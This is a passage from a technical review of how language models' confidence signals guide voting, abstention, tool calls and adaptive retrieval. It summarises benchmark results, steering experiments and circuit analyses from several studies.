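| DeepSeek-8B | HMMT 2025 | 69.8% | 77.6% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2025 | 80.1% | 80.2% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | BRUMO 2025 | 93.3% | 92.4% | 55.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | AIME 2025 | 97.1% | 97.9% | 84.7% |
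| GPT-OSS-120B | HMMT 2025 | 92.8% | 92.0% | 76.2% |

Across all twelve pairs of model and test, accuracy rose in eight, fell in three and stayed the same in one. The token savings are more consistent, but part of them comes from stopping at consensus rather than from spotting weak traces, since plain voting always uses 512 traces, however early they agree. The accuracy figures also depend on few problems. HMMT 2025 has 30, so DeepSeek-8B's gain there is equivalent to about two problems.

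Strict filtering can lower accuracy when a model is confident in its mistakes. In a separate test on finished traces, Fu and colleagues scored each trace by its last 2,048 tokens and kept the top 10%. On HMMT 2025, this raised DeepSeek-8B from 69.6% to 83.9% but lowered GPT-OSS-120B from 92.9% to 88.9%. The benefit may also require many traces. With 128 traces per question, *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that DeepConf-style scores barely changed the result of a plain vote, except when the filter kept only 10% of the traces (about 13).

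### Errors that repeat

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if the greedy answer is wrong and 15 further samples all mean the same thing. They counted such errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. As the models grew, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, but self-consistent errors did not, and in some cases became slightly more common. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes.

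Tan and colleagues then tested how well different signals separate each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, a set of science questions.

| Signal | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 0.819 | 0.633 |
| P(True) | 0.763 | 0.625 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.882 | 0.461 |
| Probe | 0.925 | 0.792 |
| Probe plus a second model's probe | 0.941 | 0.866 |

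Semantic entropy almost by definition fails to detect errors that the model repeats in every sample. When every sample has the same meaning, the entropy is zero, and no right answer can score lower. The model's probabilities, its own verdict and its hidden states also contain less evidence of these errors, which is more informative because the definition of semantic entropy doesn't require it.

How often a model's samples agree on a wrong answer depends on the model and the test. Ding analysed 265,000 samples that 53 students had drawn for a course, 50 per question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. About seven in ten of its wrong majority answers had at least 80% agreement, compared with a little under half for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini,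 which was slightly more accurate on the same questions.

Some of this agreement comes from the model preferring an option's letter rather than its content. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 multiple-choice questions, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, though with so few questions both figures are imprecise. Shuffling the options between samples would prevent a preference for one position from being mistaken for certainty.

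Newer models can be more accurate and still repeat their errors. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, a 2026 study of the US law school admission test, frontier models gave the same answer all five times on 89% to 95% of 1,037 questions, including most of those they got wrong. Voting corrected 18 of GPT-5's answers and made none wrong. Small models' answers agreed on only 35% to 45% of questions, so voting could correct more of them, but it also turned more correct answers into wrong ones. For a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek R1, voting corrected 98 answers and made 58 wrong.

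Reasoning seems to make a model's errors more alike. Althoubi ran the same Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off and measured the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem match. Turning reasoning on raised this probability from 0.30 to 0.49 for the 32-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and raised it in all ten comparisons across two model sizes and five tests. This should make voting less effective, but reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right, from 37% to 14%. The two effects roughly cancelled, and on MATH-500 a vote among eight samples removed about a quarter of a single sample's errors with reasoning on or off.

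### Whether a second model helps

A different model may not repeat the first one's mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues therefore passed the first model's answer through a second model, trained a probe on the second model's hidden states, and combined its score with that of a probe on the first model. For Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on SciQ, this raised the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.845 with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and to 0.879 with a 70-billion-parameter one. The 70-billion-parameter model's probe scored 0.874 on its own, so most of the larger gain came from that probe rather than from combining the two scores.

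Ding found much more overlap. On the 14 GPQA questions that GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both got wrong, they chose the same wrong option ten times, when about five matches would be expected from how often each model picks each wrong letter. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies counted different things. Ding counted only questions that both models got wrong, and two models choosing among three wrong options can easily pick the same one. Tan and colleagues used free-text answers and counted all of the first model's self-consistent errors, including those on questions that the second model got right.

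Correlated errors reduce what each additional model contributes. If N voters are each right with probability p and the average correlation between them is ρ, then, as *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) shows, the variance of the share that is right is

p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

A panel of N judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ is equivalent to N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten models acting as judges, which makes the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. At that correlation, no number of judges would be equivalent to more than five independent ones. The errors of the most accurate judges were more strongly correlated, even when the models came from different companies.

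A vote among several models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one of the models was right. The models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) took twelve answers per question from Qwen3-235B and compared ways of choosing one. Consensus across several models beat self-consistency on all seven tests, by 0.5 to 20 percentage points. Consensus still fails when the models share an error, so anyone who accepts an answer because two models agree needs to measure how often those models are wrong together on similar questions.

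## Whether models act on their own confidence without an outside rule

In the loops described so far, a program outside the model reads the confidence signal and applies the threshold. A model that is allowed to abstain could do both itself. Its answers alone can't show whether it does, because it may instead be abstaining in response to the topic, the difficulty of the question or the wording of the prompt. A test has to rule out these explanations.

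In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran and colleagues ran a four-phase test of this kind on GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B.

### Confidence first, then the option to abstain

In Phase 1, each model answered 1,000 factual questions with four options and no way to abstain. Kumaran and colleagues calibrated the probability of the chosen option on 1,000 other questions and used the result as the model's confidence. In a separate call, they showed the model its answer and asked it to rate the answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

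Phase 2 repeated the questions with abstaining as a fifth option. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct option and advised the model that it was "better to be safe than sorry". In fact, every question had a correct option. Kumaran and colleagues then fitted

P(abstain) = σ(β₀ + β₁ × confidence + β₂ × difficulty)

where confidence comes from Phase 1 and difficulty is based on how often GPT-4o got the question right over 20 runs with the options shuffled. If GPT-4o simply avoided hard questions, difficulty should predict abstention about as well as confidence does. Instead, confidence predicted it far better than difficulty, the availability of relevant Wikipedia text or features of the question's wording. A rise of 0.1 in confidence lowered the probability of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. Confidence also predicted abstention in the other three models. A fifth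 model, Llama 3.1 70B, abstained on only 4% of questions, so Kumaran and colleagues left it out of the analysis.

Confidence was the best of these predictors, but it left most of GPT-4o's choices unexplained. A regression on confidence alone had a fit of 0.106, where 0 is no better than always predicting the average abstention rate and 1 is perfect prediction.

### What GPT-4o lost by abstaining

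The table shows GPT-4o's results as shares of all 1,000 questions. The last row shows the calculated results if the model abstained equally often but at random.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 63.7% | 36.3% | 0% | 63.7% |
| Phase 2 | 30.0% | 13.4% | 56.6% | 69.1% |
| Random abstention | 27.6% | 15.8% | 56.6% | 63.7% |

By abstaining, GPT-4o avoided 22.9 points of wrong answers but lost 33.7 points of right ones. That is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least about 1.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good. Abstaining at random would have lost only 2.4 more points of right answers.

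The confidence scores could have supported a much better choice of which questions to answer. GPT-4o's Phase 1 confidence had an AUROC of 0.746 on these questions. If the scores for right and wrong answers followed normal curves of equal width, an outside threshold that had GPT-4o answer the same share of questions would raise its accuracy on the questions it answered from 69.1% to about 82%.

One reason for the poor choices may be that abstention also depended on a worse signal. GPT-4o's stated ratings had an AUROC of 0.546, barely above chance, but adding them to the regression clearly improved its predictions of when GPT-4o would abstain. The same was true of the other three models. In Gemma, the hidden state just before the answer predicted abstention better than both confidence measures combined. Kumaran and colleagues could not identify what additional information the hidden state contained,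 but it was apparently not better knowledge of which answers were right. They trained a probe to predict correctness from the same hidden state, and whatever the probe found beyond the two confidence measures did not help predict abstention.

### Changing the activations

In Phase 3, Kumaran and colleagues tested whether confidence causes abstention, which a regression cannot show. They used activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's hidden state while it runs. To build the vector, they took 25 questions on which Gemma's best answer was much more probable than the abstain option and 25 on which the gap was small. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the groups did not differ in accuracy. The vector was the difference between the two groups' average hidden states.

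They added or subtracted this vector while Gemma responded to 500 other questions. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of questions under the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% under the strongest push towards high confidence, compared with about 28% without steering. Accuracy on the questions it answered was only slightly lower under the strongest high-confidence push (53.7%) than under the strongest low-confidence push (59.2%). Gemma's abstentions, like GPT-4o's, were apparently only loosely related to its errors.

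Kumaran and colleagues then estimated that 67% of the steering's effect came from a shift in probability from the abstain option to the real answers, and 26% from a change in how readily Gemma abstained at a given level of confidence.

The 67% figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because the measure of shifted confidence includes the probability of the abstain option itself. Gemma picks whichever option is most probable, so a rise in that probability nearly amounts to abstaining. The steering vector has the same problem, since Kumaran and colleagues chose its 50 questions partly by the probability of abstaining. The experiment shows that this direction in the hidden states controls abstention, but the direction might represent confidence in the answer, willingness to abstain, or a mixture. Kumaran and colleagues built the vector from Phase 2 to match the setting in which they used it.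 A vector built from Phase 1, when Gemma could not abstain, would have better separated confidence from willingness to abstain.

### Telling the model where to set the threshold

In Phase 4, the prompt told the model to rate its confidence silently and abstain if it was below a threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. Every model abstained more often at higher thresholds, and Phase 1 confidence still predicted which questions a model would answer. But the models did not follow the threshold precisely.

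The last column of the table gives the value of T at which a model with 80% confidence was equally likely to answer or abstain. A model that followed the instruction exactly would have a value of 80%.

| Model | Abstained in Phase 2 | Effective threshold at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27.2% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 46% |
| Qwen 80B | 43.8% | 67.1% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 82.0% | 75.7% |

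When GPT-4o was instructed to abstain only if its confidence was below 46%, it still abstained about half the time at 80% confidence. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose by only about 1.1 percentage points for each 10-point increase in the instructed threshold.

The wording of the prompt also mattered. With the prompt used for the other models, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues tried 20 paraphrases and chose one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. A developer who writes a threshold into a prompt would need to test what rule the model actually follows, and retest after changing the model or the wording.

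### When the prompt invites abstention

Abstention can also rise because a prompt offers it. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite logic problems that asked whether a conclusion was true or false. Every conclusion was one or the other. Adding "Unknown" as a third option lowered accuracy by 19.8 percentage points on average, and the models chose it 34.5% of the time. Adding an irrelevant word instead, either "Triangular" or "Cerulean", had nearly the same effect. In one response, a model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty.

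When Ling and colleagues removed the extra option, the models correctly answered about 66% of the questions they had abstained on. The researchers take this as evidence that the models could have answered. But guessing between true and false would get 50% right, so if the models either knew an answer or guessed, they knew only about a third of these answers. The questions they abstained on were also harder than average, since the models got 79% of the full set right without the extra option. The extra option caused unnecessary abstention, but the models' choices were still somewhat related to their uncertainty.

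Some of these responses may not have been abstentions. Both sources of problems include conclusions that the premises do not settle, for which "Unknown" is the correct label. A model that picks "Unknown" on a problem whose correct answer is true or false may have made a mistake in logic. When Ling and colleagues asked the models why they had abstained, at least 94.6% of the explanations cited the problem rather than the model's own ability. Ling and colleagues interpret this as a failure of introspection, but the explanations are equally consistent with a mistake in logic.

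When "Unknown" was added to questions with four options, the models chose it at most 7.4% of the time, even on a set of logic questions where they got only 51% to 73% right. Kumaran and colleagues also used four-option questions, so the extra option alone probably doesn't explain why GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them. The warning in their prompt is a more likely cause, although the two studies used different models and questions.

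### Passing a question to a teammate

A prompt that recommends caution may lead a model to imitate cautious text. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tried to avoid this with the Delegate Game, in which abstaining has a practical purpose. A model sees how well a teammate answered earlier questions, then either answers each new question or passes it to the teammate. The goal is for the two to get as many right as possible between them.

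Ackerman tested whether models from 2024 and 2025 chose to answer or delegate science and factual questions that they had already answered in a separate test. He measured how strongly the decision to answer correlated with having been right before, after removing the influence of topic, question length and other visible signs of difficulty. The highest correlation was 0.3, where 1 is perfect. The correlation between delegating and the entropy of the model's original answer, a measure of its uncertainty, reached nearly 0.5. This correlation can be higher because it measures whether a model uses its uncertainty, even if that uncertainty is a poor guide to its errors.

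Visible signs of difficulty often influenced the decision to delegate as much as the model's own uncertainty did, and they could be misleading. Several models delegated questions with numerical answers more often, although they did better than average on those. Some rarely delegated even when their teammate had a perfect record. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model whose decisions made the team more accurate than its better member, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

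Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether a model can predict its own answer. It tells the model that its earlier answer was wrong, without showing that answer, and asks for a different one. In a control version, the prompt says that the earlier answer was lost and asks the model to choose again. If the model changes its answer in a share c of cases in the game and c₀ in the control, its score is

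(c − c₀) / (1 − c₀)

A model that changes 20% of its answers in the control and 60% in the game scores 0.5, which is about the best result Ackerman found. Random choice, picking implausible options or adding noise could not explain the results of GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The models that did well in this game did not always do well in the Delegate Game, so predicting an answer and judging how likely it is to be right may be separate abilities.

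These games show how models act on their uncertainty when they face realistic choices. They cannot fully establish that the uncertainty comes from inside the model, because Ackerman could control only for the outside cues that the analysis measured.

### Why models answer questions that have no answer

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, searched ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters for the components that determine whether a model answers or abstains. Their unanswerable questions included some with no definite answer, some about a passage that lacked the answer, and some that needed a document the researchers had removed.

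They first reduced the decision to a single number, which they computed before the model wrote anything:

margin = (highest logit of any token that starts an answer) − (highest logit of any token that starts an abstention)

If the best answering token has a logit of 14 and the best abstaining token has a logit of 11, the margin is +3, which favours answering. The sign of the margin matched the model's behaviour 97.6% of the time.

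The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.811, so the models had substantial information about which questions to decline. But the margin was zero or more on 27% of the unanswerable questions, with a range from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst. The models also wrongly leaned towards abstaining on about 32% of answerable questions. Moving the cutoff away from zero would reduce one kind of error and increase the other.

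To find the components responsible, Nguyen and colleagues used the fact that each layer adds the outputs of its parts to the hidden state. These parts are attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. The margin is therefore approximately a sum of their contributions. Nguyen and colleagues multiplied each part's output by an adjustable gate between 0 (off) and 1 (fully on), and left the model's weights unchanged. They then found the components that matter in three steps:

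1. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
2. They continued the training with added pressure to open every gate. Components whose gates stayed closed were labelled abstention-promoting.
3. They went back to the result of the first step and added pressure to close every gate instead. Components whose gates stayed open were labelled commitment-promoting.

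Components whose gates merely followed the pressure mattered little. Nguyen and colleagues call the remaining components, a median of 5.2% of the total, the commit-abstain circuit.

Components that promoted committing to an answer tended to be in earlier layers. On unanswerable questions, the contributions pushed towards answering through the first 80% of a model's layers, whether it eventually answered or abstained. They then turned sharply towards abstaining if the model abstained, but kept pushing towards answering until about 90% of the way through if it answered.

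The late correction also seems weaker. Multiplying the output of the commitment-promoting components by 10 almost eliminated wrongful abstention, but multiplying the output of the abstention-promoting components by as much as 1,000 did not stop models from answering many unanswerable questions. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that models often answer these questions because the signal to abstain arrives late and cannot override the earlier push to answer.

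Removing the commitment-promoting components mostly made models answer questions they had previously declined, whereas this account predicts that they would abstain more. The removal also lowered the AUROC of the margin by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.07 for removing random components. The commitment-promoting components evidently carry much of the information about which questions are answerable, as well as pushing models towards an answer. The gating method can pick out components that do both, because it selects them by how much their contributions differ between answerable and unanswerable questions, regardless of which way they push overall.

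Earlier studies that Nguyen and colleagues cite found circuits that recognise familiar entities, and linked hallucinations to misfires in those circuits. A misfire could explain why a model invents facts about a person whose name merely seems familiar. It less obviously explains why a model answers from a passage that lacks the answer, since the model may recognise every name correctly. The commit-abstain circuit concerns the later choice of whether to answer, so the two findings are compatible.

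The models did not fully use the information in the circuit when choosing whether to answer. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier on the circuit's contributions, and it chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin. An equivalent classifier trained on random components reached only about 69%, so the improvement did not come just from training on labelled questions. These findings all concern unanswerable questions, and models may give wrong answers to answerable ones for other reasons.

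### Needing a tool and calling it

Low confidence can also be a reason to use a calculator or a search engine. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested whether four small Qwen and Llama models call a tool when they need one. They counted a tool as necessary if the model got the question wrong at least once in ten attempts without it. By this strict standard, a model that is right nine times out of ten still needs the tool.

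The models' choices did not match this measure of need on 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of TruthfulQA questions. The kind of error varied. On arithmetic, Qwen3-8B mostly erred by calling the calculator when it did not need to. Llama 3.2 3B called the calculator on 25% of the problems where it needed help and 31% of those where it did not, so its calls were worse than random.

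Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to predict from the hidden states whether the model needed a tool, and another to predict whether it would call one. The first probe worked fairly well on arithmetic and less well on TruthfulQA. In most of the mismatches they traced, the probe for need was right and the model's action was wrong, which they call a gap between knowing and doing.

A probe can show that information is present in the hidden states, but not that the model uses it. Cheng and colleagues trained the probe on the correct labels, so unsurprisingly it often beat the model's own choice. On arithmetic, the probe may partly have detected long or complicated expressions, which are visible in the question. When Cheng and colleagues asked the models whether they needed a tool, the correlation between the models' replies and actual need was at most 0.23. Llama 3.1 8B answered no to every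 TruthfulQA question.

The two probes' directions were nearly perpendicular in the last layers, just before the model chose its next token. Unrelated directions are usually nearly perpendicular, but in the Qwen models these two were more closely aligned in the middle layers on arithmetic, which gives some support to the idea that information about need fails to reach the decision. Steering along the direction for calling a tool corrected 66% to 100% of the mismatches, depending on the model and task, which shows that this direction affects the action. Cheng and colleagues did not steer along the direction for need, and they describe that probe's evidence as correlational. Steering along it and measuring any change in the number of tool calls would test more directly whether the models use the information.

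An outside rule can use this information even if the model does not. Cheng and colleagues forced a tool call whenever the probe predicted that the model needed one and blocked it otherwise. On new questions, this reduced Qwen3-8B's mismatches from 41.6% to 9.4% on arithmetic and from 30.5% to 19.9% on TruthfulQA. These figures measure whether tool use matched the model's need, so they do not show how much the accuracy of its final answers improved.

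## Searching for evidence when the model is unsure

A search can correct a wrong answer, which a threshold on answering cannot do. The simplest retrieval systems search once for every question, using the question as the query. This takes time and computation, and a misleading passage can lead a model to abandon a correct answer. Confidence-based retrieval tries to avoid both problems by searching only when the model is likely to need help.

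### Checking each sentence before keeping it

A long answer may need facts that the question gives no hint of. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*, therefore let the system search while the model writes. Their method, FLARE, repeats these steps for each sentence:

1. The model drafts the next sentence without any retrieved text.
2. A program checks the probability of every token in the draft. If none is below a threshold θ, it keeps the sentence and goes on to the next.
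3. Otherwise, the program turns the draft into a search query, leaving out tokens whose probability is below a second threshold, β.
4. The program puts the retrieved documents in front of the user's question, and the model rewrites the sentence.

Suppose the draft is "Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania", with a low probability on the name of the university. Biden attended the University of Delaware, so a search for the whole sentence could return pages about the wrong university. Without the doubtful words, the query is "Joe Biden attended". In another version of step 3, a second model writes a question that the doubtful phrase would answer, such as "Which university did Joe Biden attend?" The two versions worked about equally well.

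Jiang and colleagues tested FLARE with text-davinci-003, an OpenAI GPT-3.5 model. On 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require combining facts from Wikipedia articles, FLARE got 51.0% right, compared with 39.4% for one search per question and 28.2% for no search. Most of the improvement came from searching for what the model was about to write. Searching at every sentence scored 39.0% with the previous sentence as the query and 48.8% with the draft of the next one. The confidence threshold added little accuracy and mainly saved searches, since accuracy levelled off once about 60% of sentences triggered a search.

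The threshold mattered more on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions such as whether a pear would sink in water. Searching once per question lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 68.6%, while FLARE raised it to 77.3%. When more than half the sentences triggered a search, FLARE's accuracy fell too.

### Attention, hidden states and trained tokens

FLARE reacts to any improbable token, even one that nothing else in the answer depends on. Su, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DRAGIN*, instead give each token i the score

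Sᵢ = Hᵢ × aᵢ × sᵢ

where Hᵢ is the entropy at that token and aᵢ is the largest attention weight that any later token gives it, a measure of how much the later text draws on it. The factor sᵢ is 0 for common function words such as "the" and 1 for everything else. A token with entropy 1.2 and attention 0.5 scores 0.6, while one with entropy 2.0 and attention 0.1 scores only 0.2. With a threshold of 0.4, only the first would trigger a search, although the model was less sure of the second.

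DRAGIN also builds its search query from the earlier words, anywhere in the text, that the uncertain token attends to most. It then cuts the answer off at that token, and the model continues from there with the retrieved passages.

Su and colleagues ran FLARE on other models and got much worse results. On HotpotQA, another set of questions that combine several facts, Llama 2 13B got 22.3% right without searching, 18.0% with FLARE and 31.4% with DRAGIN. Combining DRAGIN's trigger with FLARE's method of writing queries gave 26.2%, so DRAGIN's trigger and its queries both contributed to the improvement over FLARE. DRAGIN needs access to attention weights, which some commercial models do not expose.

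SeaKR, by Yao, Qi and colleagues (2024), measures agreement between samples by comparing the model's hidden states. It samples 20 continuations and takes the middle-layer hidden state at the end of each. It then computes the determinant of their Gram matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of states is aligned. For two states of length 1 with cosine similarity c, the determinant is 1 − c² (before a small correction), so it is 0.19 when c is 0.9 and 1 when the states are perpendicular. A high value means the continuations disagree, and SeaKR searches when the value exceeds a threshold.

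SeaKR also uses this score to choose among three retrieved passages, keeping the one that leaves the model least uncertain. Yao and colleagues found that their ways of using the retrieved text improved results more than the search trigger did. But a passage can make a model more certain of a wrong answer. If the model leans towards a misconception, a passage that repeats it may lower the model's uncertainty more than one that corrects it.

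Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-RAG*, train the decision into the model. They add special tokens to its vocabulary, one group of which indicates whether to retrieve. Other groups rate whether a passage is relevant, whether it supports what the model wrote, and how useful the response is. GPT-4 labelled several thousand examples of each type, and Asai and colleagues trained a critic model on the labels. The critic then inserted the tokens into a larger body of text, on which they trained the final model. A program can search whenever

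p(yes) / (sum of p over all the retrieval tokens)

exceeds a threshold. The model then writes a continuation for each retrieved passage, and the probabilities of the rating tokens help to choose between them.

Unlike the other signals, the retrieval token predicts which kinds of request benefit from a search, which may not match the gaps in the model's own knowledge. Its training labels came from GPT-4, which judged whether outside documents would help produce a better response, not whether the model in training would get the answer wrong.

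The original scores for all these methods come from models of the GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 generation, and the scores depended heavily on the benchmark. When Yao and colleagues compared the methods, Self-RAG, whose training data included questions from Natural Questions, had the best exact-match score on that benchmark, 32.3%, but got only 4.6% on 2WikiMultihopQA.

### Simple estimates against elaborate pipelines

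*Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) compared 35 methods on one model, Llama 3.1 8B. Eight were complete pipelines such as FLARE, DRAGIN and SeaKR. The other 27 were general measures of uncertainty. For these, the model first answered without searching, and a small classifier then used the uncertainty score to decide whether to search once and answer again.

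The table shows the percentage of responses that contained the right answer, on 500 questions from each set. Maximum entropy is the highest entropy at any token of the first answer. IRCoT searches after each step of reasoning until the model reaches an answer, and doesn't use a confidence signal. Each question in the last three sets requires several facts.

| Method | Natural Questions | SQuAD | TriviaQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | Model calls per question |
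|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 44.6 | 17.6 | 63.6 | 31.8 | 28.6 | 10.6 | 1 |
| Always search once | 49.6 | 31.2 | 61.0 | 37.4 | 41.0 | 10.0 | 1 |
| Maximum entropy | 50.6 | 31.2 | 65.0 | 37.6 | 41.4 | 10.0 | 1.2–2.0 |
| FLARE | 45.0 | 23.8 | 64.8 | 42.4 | 37.2 | 9.0 | 2.1–5.1 |
| DRAGIN | 48.0 | 29.8 | 66.6 | 45.6 | 43.0 | 13.4 | 4.1–6.3 |
| IRCoT | 47.8 | 26.8 | 60.8 | 45.4 | 43.8 | 13.8 | 2.7–4.4 |

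On the single-fact questions, maximum entropy did about as well as the best pipelines or better, with fewer model calls. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that uncertainty measures also match the pipelines on questions that need several facts, but DRAGIN was 8 points ahead on 2WikiMultihopQA. That lead probably came from searching repeatedly, since IRCoT, which also searches repeatedly but doesn't measure confidence, did equally well. DRAGIN's trigger poorly predicted which questions the model could answer without searching, with an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.58, compared with 0.62 to 0.71 for maximum entropy.

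Some of the simple estimate's good results came from searching on almost every question. On SQuAD and all three sets of multi-fact questions, it searched at least 95% of the time. It was selective only on Natural Questions, where it searched on 73% of questions, and on TriviaQA, where it searched on 22%. It beat always searching by 1 point (five questions) on Natural Questions and by 4 points on TriviaQA, where always searching made results worse.

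### Comparing methods at an equal passage budget

*Know Before You Fetch* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) compares confidence-based rules with the best simple policy that reads no more passages on average. A simple policy either reads the same number of passages for every question or chooses at random between two fixed numbers. Beating a system that always retrieves five passages would not be enough to show that a confidence signal is useful, because reading one or two passages every time might work as well.

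Suppose a model answers 54.1% of questions correctly without passages and 77.7% with one passage, and the budget allows retrieval for only half the questions. Choosing that half at random gives an average accuracy of (54.1 + 77.7) / 2 = 65.9%. The confidence signal helps only if retrieving for the half with the lowest confidence gives more than 65.9%.

The difference between the two policies has an exact form. Let S be the set of questions for which the rule retrieves, and let D(q) be +1 if retrieval turns a wrong answer to question q right, −1 if it turns a right answer wrong, and 0 if it changes nothing. Then

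accuracy(rule) − accuracy(random) = Cov(1[q ∈ S], D(q))

where 1[q ∈ S] is 1 if the rule retrieves for q and 0 otherwise. The rule wins only if the questions it selects gain more from retrieval than the average question does. Finding the questions that the model gets wrong is not enough, because the search may fail on those questions too.

Dong and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on about 2,000 questions from each of three sets. The passages came either from a small pool supplied with each question, which usually contained the answer, or from an index of 3.5 million Wikipedia passages, where finding the answer was much harder. They measured confidence as the average log-probability of a closed-book answer, one written without passages. The adaptive rules could give the model zero, one or five passages. They chose all thresholds on one part of the questions and measured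 accuracy on the rest.

In the table, a rescue is a wrong closed-book answer that became right when the model was given five passages, and a harm is a right answer that became wrong. The last two columns give the adaptive rule's advantage over the best simple policy, in percentage points, at average budgets of 0.5 and 2 passages per question.

| Questions and model | Source | Right with none | Right with five | Rescued | Harmed | Advantage at 0.5 | Advantage at 2 |
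|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 8B | Pool | 54.1% | 84.1% | 33.7% | 3.7% | +7.5 | +1.1 |
| Natural Questions, 8B | Pool | 23.7% | 65.9% | 44.3% | 2.1% | +5.4 | +0.2 |
| MS MARCO, 8B | Pool | 14.7% | 30.8% | 18.9% | 2.8% | +2.1 | 0.0 |
| TriviaQA, 8B | Wikipedia | 54.1% | 55.5% | 14.7% | 13.2% | +3.7 | +5.1 |
| Natural Questions, 8B | Wikipedia | 23.7% | 32.3% | 16.9% | 8.4% | +2.9 | +0.6 |
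| TriviaQA, 32B | Wikipedia | 68.2% | 61.6% | 9.2% | 15.8% | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Natural Questions, 32B | Wikipedia | 34.8% | 34.6% | 12.3% | 12.5% | +1.2 | +3.5 |

When passages were scarce, using confidence raised accuracy by 1.0 to 7.5 percentage points in all seven settings. With a budget of two passages, the advantage nearly disappeared for the pools. When the simple policy could also read two or three passages for every question, it beat the adaptive rule by 1.3 points on the TriviaQA pools with a budget of two, and by 2.1 points on the Natural Questions pools with a budget of three.

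Confidence was little help in deciding how many passages to read. Among questions whose answer changed when the model read one passage, low confidence separated the answers the passage corrected from those it made wrong with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.74. For the step from one passage to five, the AUROC was only 0.44 to 0.58. This makes sense because confidence was measured before the model read anything, so it contains no information about the quality of the first passage. The search engine's similarity scores contain some of that information. They ranked the benefit of reading more passages with an AUROC of 0.69 in the Natural Questions pool and 0.61 in the MS MARCO pool, but didn't help in the other settings.

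### When a search replaces a right answer

Retrieval can make a model less accurate. When Qwen3-32B answered 1,997 TriviaQA questions, adding five Wikipedia passages corrected 9.2% of its answers but turned 15.8% from right to wrong, so accuracy fell from 68.2% to 61.6%. With only one passage, accuracy fell to 57.0%.

Dong and colleagues counted a response as right if it contained the correct answer anywhere, which favours long responses. The same passages also did harm when measured by F1, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the words of a response match the reference answer. F1 fell from 0.589 to 0.477.

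Rescue and harm rates also limit what any rule for choosing between no passages and five can achieve. A perfect rule would be right whenever either answer was right. Its accuracy would be the closed-book accuracy plus the rescue rate, which equals the five-passage accuracy plus the harm rate. Its advantage over the better of the two fixed policies is therefore

min(rescue rate, harm rate)

For Qwen3-32B on TriviaQA, the perfect rule would score 77.4%, 9.2 points above the 68.2% from never searching. The actual rule skipped the search for 86% of questions and gained 1.0 point. On the TriviaQA pools, reading five passages harmed only 3.7% of answers, so a perfect rule could beat always reading them by at most 3.7 points.

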